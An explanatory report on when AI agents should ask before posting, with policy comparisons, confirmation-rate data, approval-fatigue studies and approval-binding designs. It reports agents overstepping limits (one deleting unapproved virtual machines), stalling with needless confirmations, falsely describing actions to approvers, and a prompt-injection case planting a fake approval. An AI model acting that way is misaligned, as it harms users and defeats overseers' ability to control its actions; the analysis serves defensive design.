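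| Edit an old post | Ask | No prompt required | Should ask | Not stated |
| Vote on a post | Probably ask | No prompt required | Unclear | Not stated |
| Follow a thread | Ask if it turns on notifications | No prompt required | Unclear | Not stated |
| Delete an old post | Ask | Ask if the deletion is permanent | Should ask | Stated only for calendar events |

Votes are the hardest actions to classify. A vote expresses the user's opinion to other people, even without words, so it plausibly "represents" the user under OpenAI's rule. Google's rule would cover a vote only if clicking an arrow counts as submitting a form or changing the user's data.

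The table shows that Claude must ask before it permanently deletes a message but not before it posts one, although a post can be just as hard to undo.

### Who can change the rule

With OpenAI's models, OpenAI and the developer set the policy, and the developer's code can enforce it. Anthropic gives the most direct control to the user, who chooses a mode, but no user can change how a few actions are handled. Microsoft lets users or administrators decide which sites the agent may visit. That doesn't help someone who wants the agent to read a forum but ask before posting there. Google's help page describes how to turn off auto browse and how to remove sites where Gemini can sign in, but it doesn't describe a setting that makes Gemini ask more often.

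Manual approval in Claude's Cowork panel is the closest setting in these documents to "ask me before every post," but it also prompts the user about ordinary clicks. In any of the four products, the user can instead write the rule into the task: "Show me the reply and wait for my answer before you post it." This causes only one interruption. But unless the harness also blocks the click, the rule works only if the model still follows it when it is about to post.

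## How reliably do agents ask?

In OpenAI's tests since January 2025, agents asked before just over 90% of the actions that required confirmation, and before nearly all payments. Newer models have not clearly done better. The results include no separate figure for forum replies or other public posts.

### Recall and precision

Confirmation recall is the share of required prompts that the agent made. Precision is the share of the agent's prompts that the policy required.

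- Recall = required prompts shown / (required prompts shown + required prompts missed)
- Precision = required prompts shown / all prompts shown

Suppose an agent carries out ten tasks like the printer one. It makes 400 clicks, ten of which publish a reply. It asks the user 12 times, nine times before a reply and three times before a harmless search. Its recall is 9/10, or 90%, and its precision is 9/12, or 75%.

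An agent that asks before every click has perfect recall, because it never posts without asking. But only 10 of its 400 prompts are for replies, so its precision is 2.5%, and most people would find it quicker to use the forum themselves than to answer every prompt.

Both numbers depend on the policy. If the policy doesn't require a prompt before posting, an agent can have perfect recall and still publish every reply without asking. Scores from companies with different rules are therefore hard to compare.

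### OpenAI's 2025 tests

OpenAI's first test covered 607 tasks in 20 categories of risky action, such as making financial transactions, sending emails and deleting calendar events. Operator asked before taking these risky actions 92% of the time on average.

In May, OpenAI (2025) ran the same test on the o3 version of Operator. The July card for ChatGPT agent gave slightly lower figures for both versions of Operator.

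| Agent | January 2025 | May 2025 | July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator (GPT-4o) | 92% | 92% | 90.8% |
| Operator (o3) | not yet released | 94% | 92.1% |
| ChatGPT agent | not yet released | not yet released | 91.0% |

These differences are too small to rank the agents. With 607 tasks, a recall of 92% has a margin of error of about two percentage points. OpenAI may also have changed the test or its scoring between May and July.

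OpenAI says ChatGPT agent's 91.0% recall is also too low because the test wrongly counted successes as failures in "a large fraction" of the failed cases, but it gives no number. If half of the failures were miscounted, the true recall would be 95.5%.

ChatGPT agent did much better on the actions that OpenAI called critical. It asked before 100.0% of financial transactions, 100.0% of permission changes and 99.9% of high-stakes communications. The communications test was probably large, because even one miss in fewer than 667 attempts would round to 99.8% or lower.

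OpenAI had a second safeguard for cases in which the agent failed to ask. In "watch mode", the agent paused if the user became inactive or left the conversation while it was working somewhere sensitive, such as an email account. This kept the user present to step in, but they still had to notice the mistake in time. A printer forum probably wouldn't have counted as sensitive.

### Scores since March 2026

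With GPT-5.4, OpenAI introduced a new version of the test and also ran it on two older models. It used the same three headings for GPT-5.5 and the GPT-5.6 models. The tables don't define the score, which is presumably recall again.

| Model | Financial transactions | High-stakes communications | General confirmation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 100% | 100% | 94% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 99% | 99% | 91% |
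| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 100% | 100% | 94% |
| GPT-5.5 | 100% | 98% | 94% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 98% | 99% | 93% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 98% | 98% | 94% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 100% | 99% | 93% |

The last four rows come from OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) and *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026). Because the test changed, the 94% for GPT-5.4 doesn't show an improvement on the 91.0% for ChatGPT agent. On the new test, the general score stayed between 91% and 94% from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.6, although the models became more capable in other ways.

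Sol and Terra each asked before 98% of financial transactions, while GPT-5.5 asked before all of them. The difference could be due to chance, since OpenAI doesn't give the number of tasks beside these scores. But if the scores are accurate, Sol and Terra would each make about one transaction in 50 without asking first.

OpenAI wrote the policy, trained the models and ran the tests, so these figures are not independent. Results from elsewhere often measure something different. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Computer Use Model Card*, for instance, uses Online-Mind2Web and WebVoyager, which measure how well agents complete tasks on websites. An agent could do that perfectly without ever asking the user anything. Zheng and colleagues' WebGuard tests whether a model recognises a risky action. An agent needs this ability to ask at the right moment, but having it doesn't mean the agent will stop.

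### Public posts

A forum reply would most likely fall under "general confirmation", which also covers many other actions. A public accusation against a named person might count as a high-stakes communication. Neither category's score measures how often agents ask before posting on a forum.

An agent can have a high average and still rarely ask in one category. If it asked before 96% of actions in each of 19 categories but only 16% in the twentieth, its average would still be 92%. There is no evidence that posting is such a category, but the average doesn't rule it out.

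The closest result comes from a different test in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). OpenAI gave its models tasks in realistic workplace applications, including email, messaging and web browsing, and counted how many ended in an outcome the user hadn't authorised. The tasks were deliberately difficult, with ambiguous instructions and similar-looking resources, but each could be completed safely. OpenAI ran the test with and without a written confirmation policy.

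| Model | Unauthorised messages, no policy | Unauthorised messages, with policy | Unauthorised transactions, no policy | Unauthorised transactions, with policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 15.6% | 7.3% | 33.5% | 5.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 10.6% | 6.6% | 24.6% | 4.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.9% | 8.4% | 38.0% | 7.4% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1.7% | 1.4% | 6.8% | 4.3% |

OpenAI calls the first category "unauthorized external communication". It covers more than public posting. A private email to the wrong customer would presumably count.

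For the three GPT-5.6 models, the policy reduced unauthorised transactions by more than 80%, but unauthorised messages by only 35% to 53%. One possible reason is that a payment usually has an obvious last step, whereas an agent may treat sending a message as part of the task. If so, a written policy would be less effective at preventing unauthorised forum posts than unauthorised purchases.

Astra sent far fewer unauthorised messages than the older models even without the policy, so most of its advantage must come from something else, such as better training. But this test doesn't measure recall, because an agent can avoid an unauthorised message by asking first, choosing the right recipient or sending nothing, and all three count as success. The rates also don't predict how often such messages would occur in ordinary use, because OpenAI chose difficult cases.

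### Why an agent may not ask

OpenAI studied GPT-5.6 Sol's work as a coding agent inside the company and found two common causes of unwanted actions. The model was too eager to finish, and it interpreted instructions too permissively, treating anything the user hadn't explicitly and unambiguously prohibited as allowed.

In one case, a user authorised Sol to delete three virtual machines (simulated computers running on a server). Sol couldn't find them where it looked, so it chose three others without asking, stopped their running processes and deleted working files. Sol later acknowledged that unsaved work on one machine might be lost, and it stopped after the user objected.

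The user had approved a deletion, but not of those machines. On the printer forum, an agent with permission to delete three old posts might similarly fail to find them and delete three others. A test that only checked whether the user had approved a deletion would count this as a success. To catch the error, it would also have to check whether the approval covered the posts the agent deleted.

OpenAI says the rate of such behaviour was low, though higher than with GPT-5.5. The tasks involved coding in OpenAI's own systems, so the rate may differ for agents on websites.

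### Unnecessary confirmations

Agents can also ask when they should simply continue, such as when the user has already told them what to do. For example, a user might tell an agent to search the forum for a printer fault, and the agent might reply, "Would you like me to search the forum?"

OpenAI's GPT-5.4 card lists "Requesting Unnecessary Confirmations" among deceptive behaviours. Earlier OpenAI research had found it in GPT-5.1 Thinking and also classed it as deceptive. The GPT-5.6 card limits the term to cases where an agent asks for permission as a way to avoid the task, even though it could already act and no policy or ambiguity requires it to wait.

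The card doesn't explain why this is deceptive, but the likely reason is that the question implies the agent needs an answer before it can continue, when it has put off work it could have done. OpenAI also tests for another misleading excuse, in which an agent promises to keep working in the background but has no way to do so.

The definition leaves out questions that a policy requires, such as the one OpenAI's rules demand before a post.

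#### Measuring unnecessary questions

To estimate how common the fault would be in GPT-5.4, OpenAI removed identifying details from ChatGPT users' conversations with GPT-5.2 Thinking and had GPT-5.4 write a new final response to each. An automatic process then labelled the responses. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues tested this general method on several models and kinds of misbehaviour in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. The method's forecasts were generally within a factor of two to five of the actual rates, but one was 21 times too low.

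Williams and colleagues excluded API and Codex traffic and generated only one response per conversation. Their method is therefore better for detecting needless questions in chat than for counting prompts during a long browser task.

The GPT-5.6 card has a different test, which measures whether a second model can detect the fault, for instance by reading the reasoning the agent writes before it acts. A high score would mean that the fault is easy to detect, but it wouldn't show how often the fault occurs.

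Neither test gives a browser agent's precision, and OpenAI's tables of confirmation results omit it too. An agent that asks only before posts and payments could have the same published recall of 94% as one that also asks about 20 harmless clicks in every task, even though the second would interrupt the user far more often.

### What 91% recall could mean over a year

Suppose a user's agent makes 200 public posts or edits a year and should ask the user before each one. With 91% recall, it asks before 182 and publishes the other 18 without asking.

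Now suppose that one write in 20 is wrong in a way the user would have noticed. That gives ten wrong writes a year. If the agent is as likely to ask before a wrong write as before a correct one, the user should expect 9% of the ten, or about one a year, to go out without review.

The one-in-20 rate is only an assumption, although the first version of Operator made serious errors at that rate without safeguards. With 94% recall, the expected number of unreviewed wrong posts falls to 0.6. These figures leave out wrong posts that the user reviews but approves anyway.

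#### If the errors are not independent

The calculation assumes that writing a bad post and failing to ask about it are independent. They may not be, because one misunderstanding can cause both. An agent that misinterprets "Save" as storing a private draft may enter unfinished text and click without asking.

Suppose the agent asks before 92% of its correct writes but only 70% of its wrong ones. It would still ask before about 182 of the 200, so its recall would still be about 91%. But three wrong posts a year would go out unreviewed instead of one, a difference that recall alone doesn't show.

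Prompt injection could completely invalidate the assumption. A malicious comment might tell the agent to publish the user's serial number and claim that the user has already approved it. If the agent trusts the comment, it will both write the harmful post and publish it without asking. One successful attack of this kind a year would raise the expected number of unreviewed wrong posts from 0.9 to 1.9.

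Newer models are harder to attack. In OpenAI's own test, hidden instructions succeeded in 0.21% of attempts against Astra, down from 3.77% against Sol. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems for such weaknesses, used selected attacks and estimated that at least one of 15 attempts would succeed in 8.5% of scenarios against Astra, compared with 27.0% against Sol. These tests don't measure how often a successful attack would also stop the agent from asking, so that number is still missing from the calculation.

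## Do people read what they approve?

Asking before posting protects the user only if the user looks at the post before answering. People do look at some prompts, but they look less carefully when they have to answer many similar ones. In software, this decline in attention is called approval fatigue. Psychologists call the general effect habituation, a weakening response to something a person meets repeatedly.

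### Browser warnings in 2013

Much of what researchers know about this comes from studies of security warnings. In *Alice in Warningland*, Akhawe and Felt (2013) recorded whether people left a website or continued when Chrome or Firefox warned them about it. Their data covered 25.4 million warnings, mostly from May and June 2013, and came from telemetry, the usage data that a browser sends to its maker if the user agrees.

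The table shows how often they continued. An SSL warning appears when the browser can't verify that it has a secure connection to the right site.

| Warning | Firefox | Chrome |
|---|---|---|
| Malware | 7.2% | 23.2% |
| Phishing | 9.1% | 18.0% |
| SSL | 33.0% | 70.2% |

Users obeyed five of the six warnings more than half the time. The exception, Chrome's SSL warning, may look less effective than it was, because Chrome showed it again on every visit, while Firefox saved a user's decision to trust a site. Akhawe and Felt imagine a user who leaves one suspicious site but visits another nine times. Firefox would record that the user continued past one warning out of two, and Chrome nine out of ten, for the same behavior. An approval rate therefore depends partly on how often the software repeats a question the user has already answered.

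The timing of clicks on Chrome's SSL warnings suggests that many people decided without reading much. Of the users who continued past a warning, 47% did so within 1.5 seconds, long enough to read about six words. Of those who left, 47% had done so within 3.5 seconds. Users also continued faster, and more often, past the most common type of SSL error than past rarer ones. This fits approval fatigue, but there are other possible reasons. For instance, an expired certificate is one of the rarer errors and often appears on a site that used to work, so it may surprise people more.

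#### Do users click through 90% of warnings?

The field study found overall click-through rates of 33.0% and 70.2% for SSL warnings, and 81.8% for the type of SSL error that Chrome users ignored most often. These rates don't support the claim in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) that users click through more than 90% of SSL warnings without reading them. Telemetry also can't show whether somebody read a warning before continuing.

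Rates of 90% do appear in an older laboratory study that Akhawe and Felt review, but they describe old warnings in an artificial setting. In 2009, Sunshine and colleagues gave 100 people tasks that triggered SSL warnings. On a bank's website, 90% of those using Firefox 2 or Internet Explorer 7 continued past the warning, compared with 55% of those using Firefox 3, which had a different warning. When Sotirakopoulos and colleagues repeated the experiment, more than 40% of their participants said that the laboratory had influenced them, either because they felt safe there or because they wanted to finish the task.

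### What repetition does to attention

Wang and colleagues' broader point, that repeated prompts wear down attention, has better support. In *Harder to Ignore?*, Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues (2014) showed people the same pop-up either a few times or many times, then changed the text in one part of it and measured how many responded to the change. With the ordinary pop-up, the share who responded after many repetitions was about a third of the share who responded after a few.

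*Tuning Out Security Warnings* (Vance, Jenkins and colleagues, 2018) reports that in an earlier version of the experiment, which gave everyone many repetitions, only 14% of participants noticed the change immediately.

These were artificial tasks in which the pop-ups came in quick succession, so Vance and colleagues ran two slower experiments. In the first, they tracked people's eye movements and brain activity while showing them warnings on five consecutive workdays. Attention fell over the week and recovered only partly overnight. In the second, people installed apps on their phones over three weeks and saw warnings about the permissions each app wanted. By the end, people heeded the warnings substantially less, even though these came at a more natural pace.

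In the online experiment reported in *The Fog of Warnings*, people who had become used to a frequent, harmless notification paid less attention to a security warning that appeared only once, and were less likely to obey it. The effect was stronger when the notification and the warning looked alike.

This is a problem for an agent that asks before every action. By the time the printer reply is ready, the user may have approved 30 searches and scrolls in confirmation boxes that look exactly like the one for posting it.

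### Reports of agents damaging files

In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) studied 290 public reports, from February 2024 to March 2026, about agents misusing their access to a computer's files. GitHub issues made up 205 of them, and the rest came from social media, product forums, blogs and a public database of security flaws. They left out duplicates and cases where the user had explicitly requested the destructive action. In 158 reports, somebody had suffered confirmed harm, such as an erased drive. The others described attacks that somebody had demonstrated, or weaknesses that had not yet led to any known damage.

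Zhong and colleagues labelled 100 reports by hand, had an agent label all 290, and then reviewed its labels. A report could have several causes. The user's review of the agent's actions contributed to 105 of them, in one or both of these ways:

- In 80 reports, the agent's actions were approved automatically. Some users had turned on "YOLO mode", which lets an agent act without asking.
- In 31 reports, the prompt told the user too little. A request to run `python3 setup.py`, for example, looks routine, but approving it runs whatever code the script contains.

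Neither group singles out users who approve a clear prompt without reading it. The larger group is mostly evidence about people who had stopped receiving prompts, perhaps because they were tired of them.

The counts also don't give a rate for users in general, because nobody counted the sessions in which nothing went wrong. A person whose agent wipes a folder may well report it, but a person who reads the prompt and refuses has nothing to report.

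For the same reason, the 80 reports don't show how dangerous automatic approval is. They make up 28% of the total. If 28% of all sessions ran with automatic approval, those sessions would be no more likely than others to end in a report. If only 5% did, they would be more than seven times as likely.

### What software practitioners say they do

In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) asked people who use agents for software work how they handle permission requests. They interviewed 18 practitioners between June and August 2026 and used the answers to write a survey, which 115 people completed. Of these, 107 answered the questions about permissions, where they could choose more than one description of their behaviour.

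| Answer | Share of 107 |
|---|---|
| I read requests carefully | 47.7% |
| I skim them | 33.6% |
| I check which file the request names | 31.8% |
| I approve by default | 20.6% |
| I have become less careful over time | 33.6% |
| I check writes, deletions and requests for higher privileges more carefully | 76.6% |
| I check unexpected requests more carefully | 63.6% |

The interviews help explain the skimming. One practitioner said that having to click something every ten seconds defeated the purpose of using a faster tool. Another worried about permissions at first but stopped caring after many similar requests.

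The 76.6% figure is encouraging for anyone who wants agents to ask before posting, because it suggests that people try to save their attention for actions that change something. But the figure is self-reported, and people may be less careful than they think. In the same survey, 70.1% said they pay close attention to permissions, yet fewer than half said they read the requests carefully. Salerno and colleagues also recruited participants through professional contacts and social media, so people with strong opinions about agents may be overrepresented.

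One paper describes an experiment by another researcher, Yan, in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of agent actions. The experiment didn't rely on self-reports. Some of the actions went beyond what the agent should have done, and most of those went ahead because a person explicitly approved them.

### Approvals in Claude Code

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of the company's coding agent approve 97% of its permission prompts. Salerno and colleagues cite an earlier Anthropic figure of 93%, but the two figures may not cover the same users or kinds of prompt, so they don't show that approval has become more automatic.

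Many users have also arranged to receive fewer prompts. In June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that lets certain commands run without approval, and that share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips all permission prompts.

Anthropic reports this trend across all users and doesn't break it down by experience. The growth could come from individuals who relax their settings as they get used to the agent, or from new users who choose loose settings on their first day. A third of Salerno and colleagues' respondents said they had become less careful, which is some evidence for the first explanation.

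#### The planted command

Anthropic also reports an experiment in which a research vendor paid 1,053 professional software testers to work in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. At one point in each session, the vendor replaced the text of a permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Approving it was harmless because only the text had changed.

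Only 143 of the testers, or 13.6%, refused. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, roughly the same threefold decline that Bravo-Lillo and colleagues found with pop-ups.

Anthropic published the result to support its decision to replace most of these prompts with an automatic check, so it had an interest in showing that people review commands badly. The testers also had no code of their own at risk, which may have made them more willing to approve, as with the laboratory studies of SSL warnings.

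The decline during a session may also reflect differences between testers. People who click quickly get through more prompts, so the testers who reached 50 prompts may have been less careful from the start. Anthropic doesn't say whether the vendor chose the position of the dangerous prompt at random. Even if the position was random, a dangerous prompt placed late in a session would mostly reach people whose sessions contained many prompts.

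### Does a 97% approval rate show inattention?

A high approval rate can mean that users aren't reading the prompts, or that the agent rarely proposes anything worth refusing. If users refuse 30 of 1,000 prompts, the approval rate is 97%. They may have caught every bad proposal if there were 30, but they caught at most 10% if there were 300.

Anthropic suspects that many users approve commands reflexively, and points out that users of the same product reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, which shows they are willing to say no. But a plan contains more to disagree with than a single command, and a user may reject a reasonable plan because they prefer another approach. The comparison therefore doesn't show that users should have refused more commands.

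The planted command is better evidence because every tester should have refused it, so good proposals can't explain why most approved it. But some testers may have read the command and failed to see the danger. Anthropic also doesn't report how often testers refused harmless commands. If someone refuses 14% of all commands, refusing 14% of the dangerous ones shows no judgement. The 3% refusal rate in ordinary use makes such a high overall rate unlikely, but it comes from different people doing different work.

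#### An experiment for forum replies

Researchers could adapt the method to public posts:

1. Recruit people who already use an agent on forums, and get their consent to a study in which some prompts may contain deliberate errors.
2. Let them use it for several weeks on their own accounts and for their own purposes.
3. Randomly assign some of them to receive prompts only before public writes, and the others to receive prompts before searches and scrolls as well.
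4. In a random sample of replies, introduce one error: the wrong thread, a private detail, or a false claim such as "Cleaning the roller fixed mine".
5. Make sure the harness never publishes an altered reply, whatever the participant answers.
6. Record how many altered replies the participants refuse or correct, and how many unaltered ones.
7. At the end, ask them to reread the unaltered replies they approved and mark any they now regret.

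If participants stopped 80% of the altered replies and 2% of the unaltered ones, and regretted few of those they approved, a high approval rate would mean that the agent usually wrote good replies. If they stopped 10% of the altered replies and 3% of the others, the same approval rate would mostly mean that people hadn't noticed what they were approving. The third step would show how much the extra prompts reduce attention. Participants would probably read more carefully than usual because they knew about the planted errors, so the results would somewhat overstate how well people normally check replies.

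### From commands to public posts

Most of this evidence is about coding, and the rest is about security warnings and notifications. None of the studies measured how often people catch a bad forum reply before their agent posts it.

People may be better at checking replies than shell commands, because replies are in ordinary language, while commands can be hard even for programmers to interpret. A reply also appears under the user's name, and a typical task produces one or two replies, compared with dozens of commands. But a false sentence in a fluent reply looks like all the others, while a dangerous command may look alarming. To catch a wrong model number in the printer reply, the user has to compare it with the right one.

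The closest example is an anecdote in Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production*, a collection of customer stories. An engineer named Kai uses the automatic mode for all his coding because he doesn't want to keep clicking "approve". But when Claude Code reviews another team's pull request on his behalf, he switches back to the interactive mode and checks each review himself. He treats text that colleagues will read under his name differently from code. However, this is one person's story in a vendor's marketing, and choosing to check is different from answering a prompt he didn't ask for.

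### When is a prompt worth showing?

A simple model can combine these considerations. A prompt is worth showing when

*p* × *h* × *d* > *c*

where

- *p* is the probability that the proposed action is wrong,
- *h* is the harm it would do if it went ahead,
- *d* is the probability that the user notices and stops it, and
- *c* is the cost of asking.

The left side is the harm the prompt prevents on average. The earlier calculation for unclear buttons assumed the user would catch any problem, which amounts to setting *d* to 1. It also used *p* for the probability that a click publishes something, whereas *p* here is the probability that the action is a mistake.

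In a hypothetical session of 40 steps, two are public writes and the other 38 are harmless reads. Each write has a 5% chance of being wrong, and a wrong one takes 100 minutes to fix. Answering a prompt takes 15 seconds. If the agent asks at every step, the user soon stops paying attention and notices only one wrong write in ten, compared with seven in ten if it asks only before the two writes.

| | Ask at every step | Ask only before the two writes |
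|---|---|---|
| Number of prompts | 40 | 2 |
| Cost of answering | 40 × 0.25 = 10 minutes | 2 × 0.25 = 0.5 minutes |
| Harm prevented | 2 × 0.05 × 100 × 0.1 = 1 minute | 2 × 0.05 × 100 × 0.7 = 7 minutes |
| Net result | 9 minutes lost | 6.5 minutes gained |

The 0.1 for *d* is close to the 13.6% in Anthropic's experiment. The 0.7 is a guess about what an attentive user could do, and no study supports it. But the case against asking at every step doesn't depend on either value. The two writes together cause ten minutes of expected harm, so even a user who caught every error would save only ten minutes, the same amount of time they would spend answering prompts.

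Asking before the writes is worthwhile as long as *d* is above 5%. At the 13.6% that Anthropic measured, the two prompts would prevent about 1.4 minutes of harm for half a minute of effort. At the 5% it measured after 50 or more prompts, they would prevent only about as much harm as the effort they take.

#### What changes the result

Needless prompts take time to answer and also let more harm through. In the example, the 38 extra prompts take 9.5 minutes to answer, or 0.25 minutes each. They also lower *d* from 0.7 to 0.1, which lets through another six minutes of harm, or about 0.16 minutes per prompt.

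A user can read about 60 words in a quarter of a minute. A longer reply might take a full minute to read, so *c* would be 1. The prompt would still be worthwhile at *d* = 0.7, because it would prevent an average of 3.5 minutes of harm per write. A prompt before a "Like" that takes one minute to undo would not be worthwhile, since even a perfectly attentive user would save only 0.05 minutes on average.

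The downside of asking also depends on how long the agent waits for an answer. An hour's delay may matter very little on a thread about printers. But if the user needs the agent to finish something else afterwards, the delay could be worse than the five minutes of expected harm from the reply, and the prompt wouldn't be worthwhile however carefully the user read it. An agent that can continue with other work while it waits avoids most of this problem.

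*h* is the hardest value to choose. If the printer advice is wrong, the user may need only a few minutes to delete it, while a printer owner who followed it may have spent an afternoon taking the printer apart. Designers who count only their own user's time will set *h* too low, and the agent will ask too rarely. Users who consider only their own time may also approve too easily, which lowers *d* for the posts that harm other people.

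## How can approvals be made fewer and more reliable?

A prompt that reads only "Post this reply?" interrupts the printer user without showing them anything they could object to. Wang and colleagues compared agent products in April 2026 and found many prompts nearly as bare. ChatGPT Actions, which connect ChatGPT to outside services, and the agent Manus gave almost no context by default. Claude Code showed the raw text of each command. Fuller displays, such as marked-up changes, mostly came with file edits and plans rather than the single-command prompts users see every day.

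### What the prompt should show

For the reply in the printer thread, a sound prompt could contain the following:

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Action | One public reply |
| Account | papertray_88 |
| Destination | The thread "Model 410 stopped feeding paper", in answer to the first post |
| Audience | Anyone on the web; followers of the thread also get the text by email |
| Exact text | "Another owner of this model fixed the same fault by cleaning the rubber roller. I haven't tried it yet." |
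| Other effects | None; "Also share on my linked social media account" is unticked |

The approval request has to show the complete text, with the full address of every link. A summary such as "a reply describing the roller repair" could describe either a truthful reply or one that falsely claims "Cleaning the roller fixed mine." The account matters to anyone who has a personal and a work account on the same site, or who moderates the forum. The audience is the hardest part to specify, because the harness may be unable to determine who can read a thread. In that case, it should tell the user that the reply may be public.

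For an edit, the approval prompt should show the words removed and the words added, with a few lines of surrounding text. If the agent changed one sentence of a 3,000-word wiki page and the prompt showed only the complete new version, the user couldn't spot a paragraph that the agent had deleted by mistake.

The user should also be able to correct the text instead of only accepting or refusing it. LangChain, a toolkit for building agents, lets developers offer this option.

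### Approving one exact action

Even a complete prompt fails if the agent can answer it, or if the forum receives something other than what the user saw. *Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, October 2026) turns these two failures into a test. An approval protects an action only if an attacker who controls the agent can't produce the approval, and the approval commits to exactly the action that the software then carries out. The second condition is called effect binding.

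Both conditions come from login and payment security. A bank may ask for a password and a one-time code, but a customer who types them into the same fake website gives the thief both. The code adds protection only if the thief can't get it. European rules for remote payments also link the code to the transaction. The payer must see the amount and the payee, and changing either invalidates the code.

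Approval for a reply on the printer forum should be tied to its text and thread, just as approval for a payment is tied to the amount and the payee. If the agent rewords the reply after the user has approved it, the approval should no longer work. The prompt has to appear outside the area the agent controls, because an agent that can click anywhere on the screen can also click "Allow".

#### How a bound approval works

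Kodathala and colleagues built a system of this kind, ASU, for agents that act through tool calls. It would handle a forum reply as follows:

1. The agent asks a gateway, a program on a separate machine, to post the reply.
2. The gateway converts the request into a standard description that includes every detail of the action. From this it computes a digest, a short string that would almost certainly be different if even one character of the description changed.
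3. The gateway creates the prompt from the description and shows it on the user's phone.
4. If the user approves, the phone signs a message that contains the digest.
5. The gateway carries out the description it stored, once. If the agent submits a version with a different digest, the gateway refuses it.

The agent can add an explanation, but the prompt keeps it in a collapsed box labelled as untrusted. Every recipient appears in the title.

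Kodathala and colleagues tested four situations in which something went wrong after the user approved. Attacks always succeeded when the approval covered only a run or a session, but never succeeded against ASU. Binding is therefore the more dependable half of the design, since it doesn't rely on anyone paying attention.

The display still relies on the approver's attention. In 609 test cases, a compromised agent described its action falsely. An approver that compared the display with the user's task let 54% of the attacks through when the agent wrote the prompt, and 3% when the gateway wrote it. Those 3% were actions that the rules allowed without asking. But an approver that believed the agent's explanation still let 54% through with the gateway's prompt, and 5% once the explanation was removed. A prompt for forum posts should probably leave out the agent's reasons, or at least keep them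 well apart from the reply.

The approvers in these tests were programs with assumed habits, so the percentages don't show how often people would catch an attack. Showing the prompt on a phone made no measurable difference compared with having trusted software draw it on the agent's own machine, except in one scenario where only ASU offered a standing permission. But no test compromised the machine's display, which is when a separate device would help. For an ordinary forum reply, a dialog that belongs to the browser and that the agent can't click may be enough.

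#### What existing tools do

Kodathala and colleagues also audited ten toolkits and platforms for building agents. They tested nine and read the code of the tenth.

- They could measure binding for eight approval mechanisms. Three passed, one passed in part, and in four the action could change between approval and execution.
- In none of the seven mechanisms they could test for it was there a limit on how many approvals an agent could request in one run.
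- By their reading, no toolkit produced a signed record that an outsider could use to check what the user had approved.

Google's protocol for agent payments and Microsoft's design for action-bound approvals did better, reliably tying the approval to the action. Most of the weaknesses Kodathala and colleagues found in existing designs were in the display.

The audit describes the toolkits' documented defaults, and a careful developer can close several of the gaps. It didn't cover Claude Code, Codex, Chrome or Claude's browser extension, so it doesn't show whether approvals in those products are bound to the action.

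#### Binding a click

A tool call such as `post_reply` includes the thread and the text, so a gateway can bind an approval to the call by computing a digest of both. Binding an approval to a click also requires checking the page, because a click specifies only a position on the screen.

OpenAI's November 2026 sample code for developers shows a simple version. The model's task is to open the details of a fictional parcel. Before each action, a function checks that the action is either a screenshot or an ordinary left click inside the "Show pickup details" control. The program repeats the check immediately before it clicks because, according to a comment in the code, "The page may have changed after approval". If the control has moved, the program stops with an error.

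In this sample, a rule in the code gives the approval, but the second check would be just as useful if a person gave it. The user may take ten minutes to answer, and by then new replies may have pushed the Post button down the page.

On a forum, however, the harness should check more than position. Immediately before the click, it should confirm that the browser is still signed in to the same account and on the same thread, that the box contains the approved text, and that no sharing option has changed. OpenAI's sample for a visitor's badge checks the name when the model types it and verifies the finished badge, but doesn't check the name again when the model clicks the button. Checking afterwards is fine for a badge, but on a forum other people could read the reply before the harness checked it.

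### Which actions can the user take back?

Reliable prompts still take time, and people read them less carefully as the number grows. The obvious ones to drop are those for actions that the user can easily undo. Yang, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *Task-State Governance*, sort agents' actions into three kinds:

- **Reversible** actions leave nothing behind once someone undoes them, such as typing in a draft field.
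- **Compensatable** actions have lasting effects that a further action can offset, such as a mistaken notification followed by a cancellation.
- **Irreversible** actions can't be restored, such as deleting an account's archives.

A wrong reply on the printer forum is compensatable at best. The user can post a correction, but it won't reach everyone who read the original, and deleting the reply doesn't remove the copies. If the reply reveals a serial number, a correction doesn't help at all. *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* (Metere, 2026) uses a stricter test, in which an action is reversible only if the agent's own software can restore the earlier state without anyone else's help. Posting to a public channel fails that test, and the paper lists it as irreversible. This rule is safer for a forum, because "compensatable" can make a public mistake sound less serious than it is.

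Even reversible actions need software that can undo them. Yang, Pu and colleagues built a prototype for rolling back an agent's work, TaskVM, which restored the earlier state in four of six trials. Two ordinary agents without this function restored it in none of eight. In a separate study with 37 people, participants felt more in control and trusted the agent more with TaskVM, although the agent's results were the same in both conditions. An undo button may therefore make users more willing to let an agent continue, without making the agent more accurate.

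### Five ways to ask less often

Suppose the user wants the agent to answer ten questions on the printer forum. The table compares five methods by how often they interrupt the user and whether the user sees each reply before the agent posts it.

| Method | Required interruptions | Does the user see each final text first? |
|---|---|---|
| Draft and hand-off | Up to ten, or one if the drafts wait together | Yes |
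| Plan approval | One | No |
| Grouping | One | Yes |
| Grant for the site and session | One | Only the first |
| Delay before posting | None | Only if the user looks in time |

#### Draft and hand-off

The agent can type the reply into the forum's own box and leave the user to press Post. If the harness prevents the agent from pressing Post, the agent can't approve its own work. The forum receives the text that is in the box when the user clicks, so the text can't change between approval and posting.

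The agent can no longer finish the task while the user is away. The user has to return to the browser where the draft is waiting, and by then someone else may have answered the question. The forum also controls what stands out on its page, so a ticked sharing box may be in small grey type below the button, whereas a prompt from the harness could list sharing as a separate effect.

#### Plan approval

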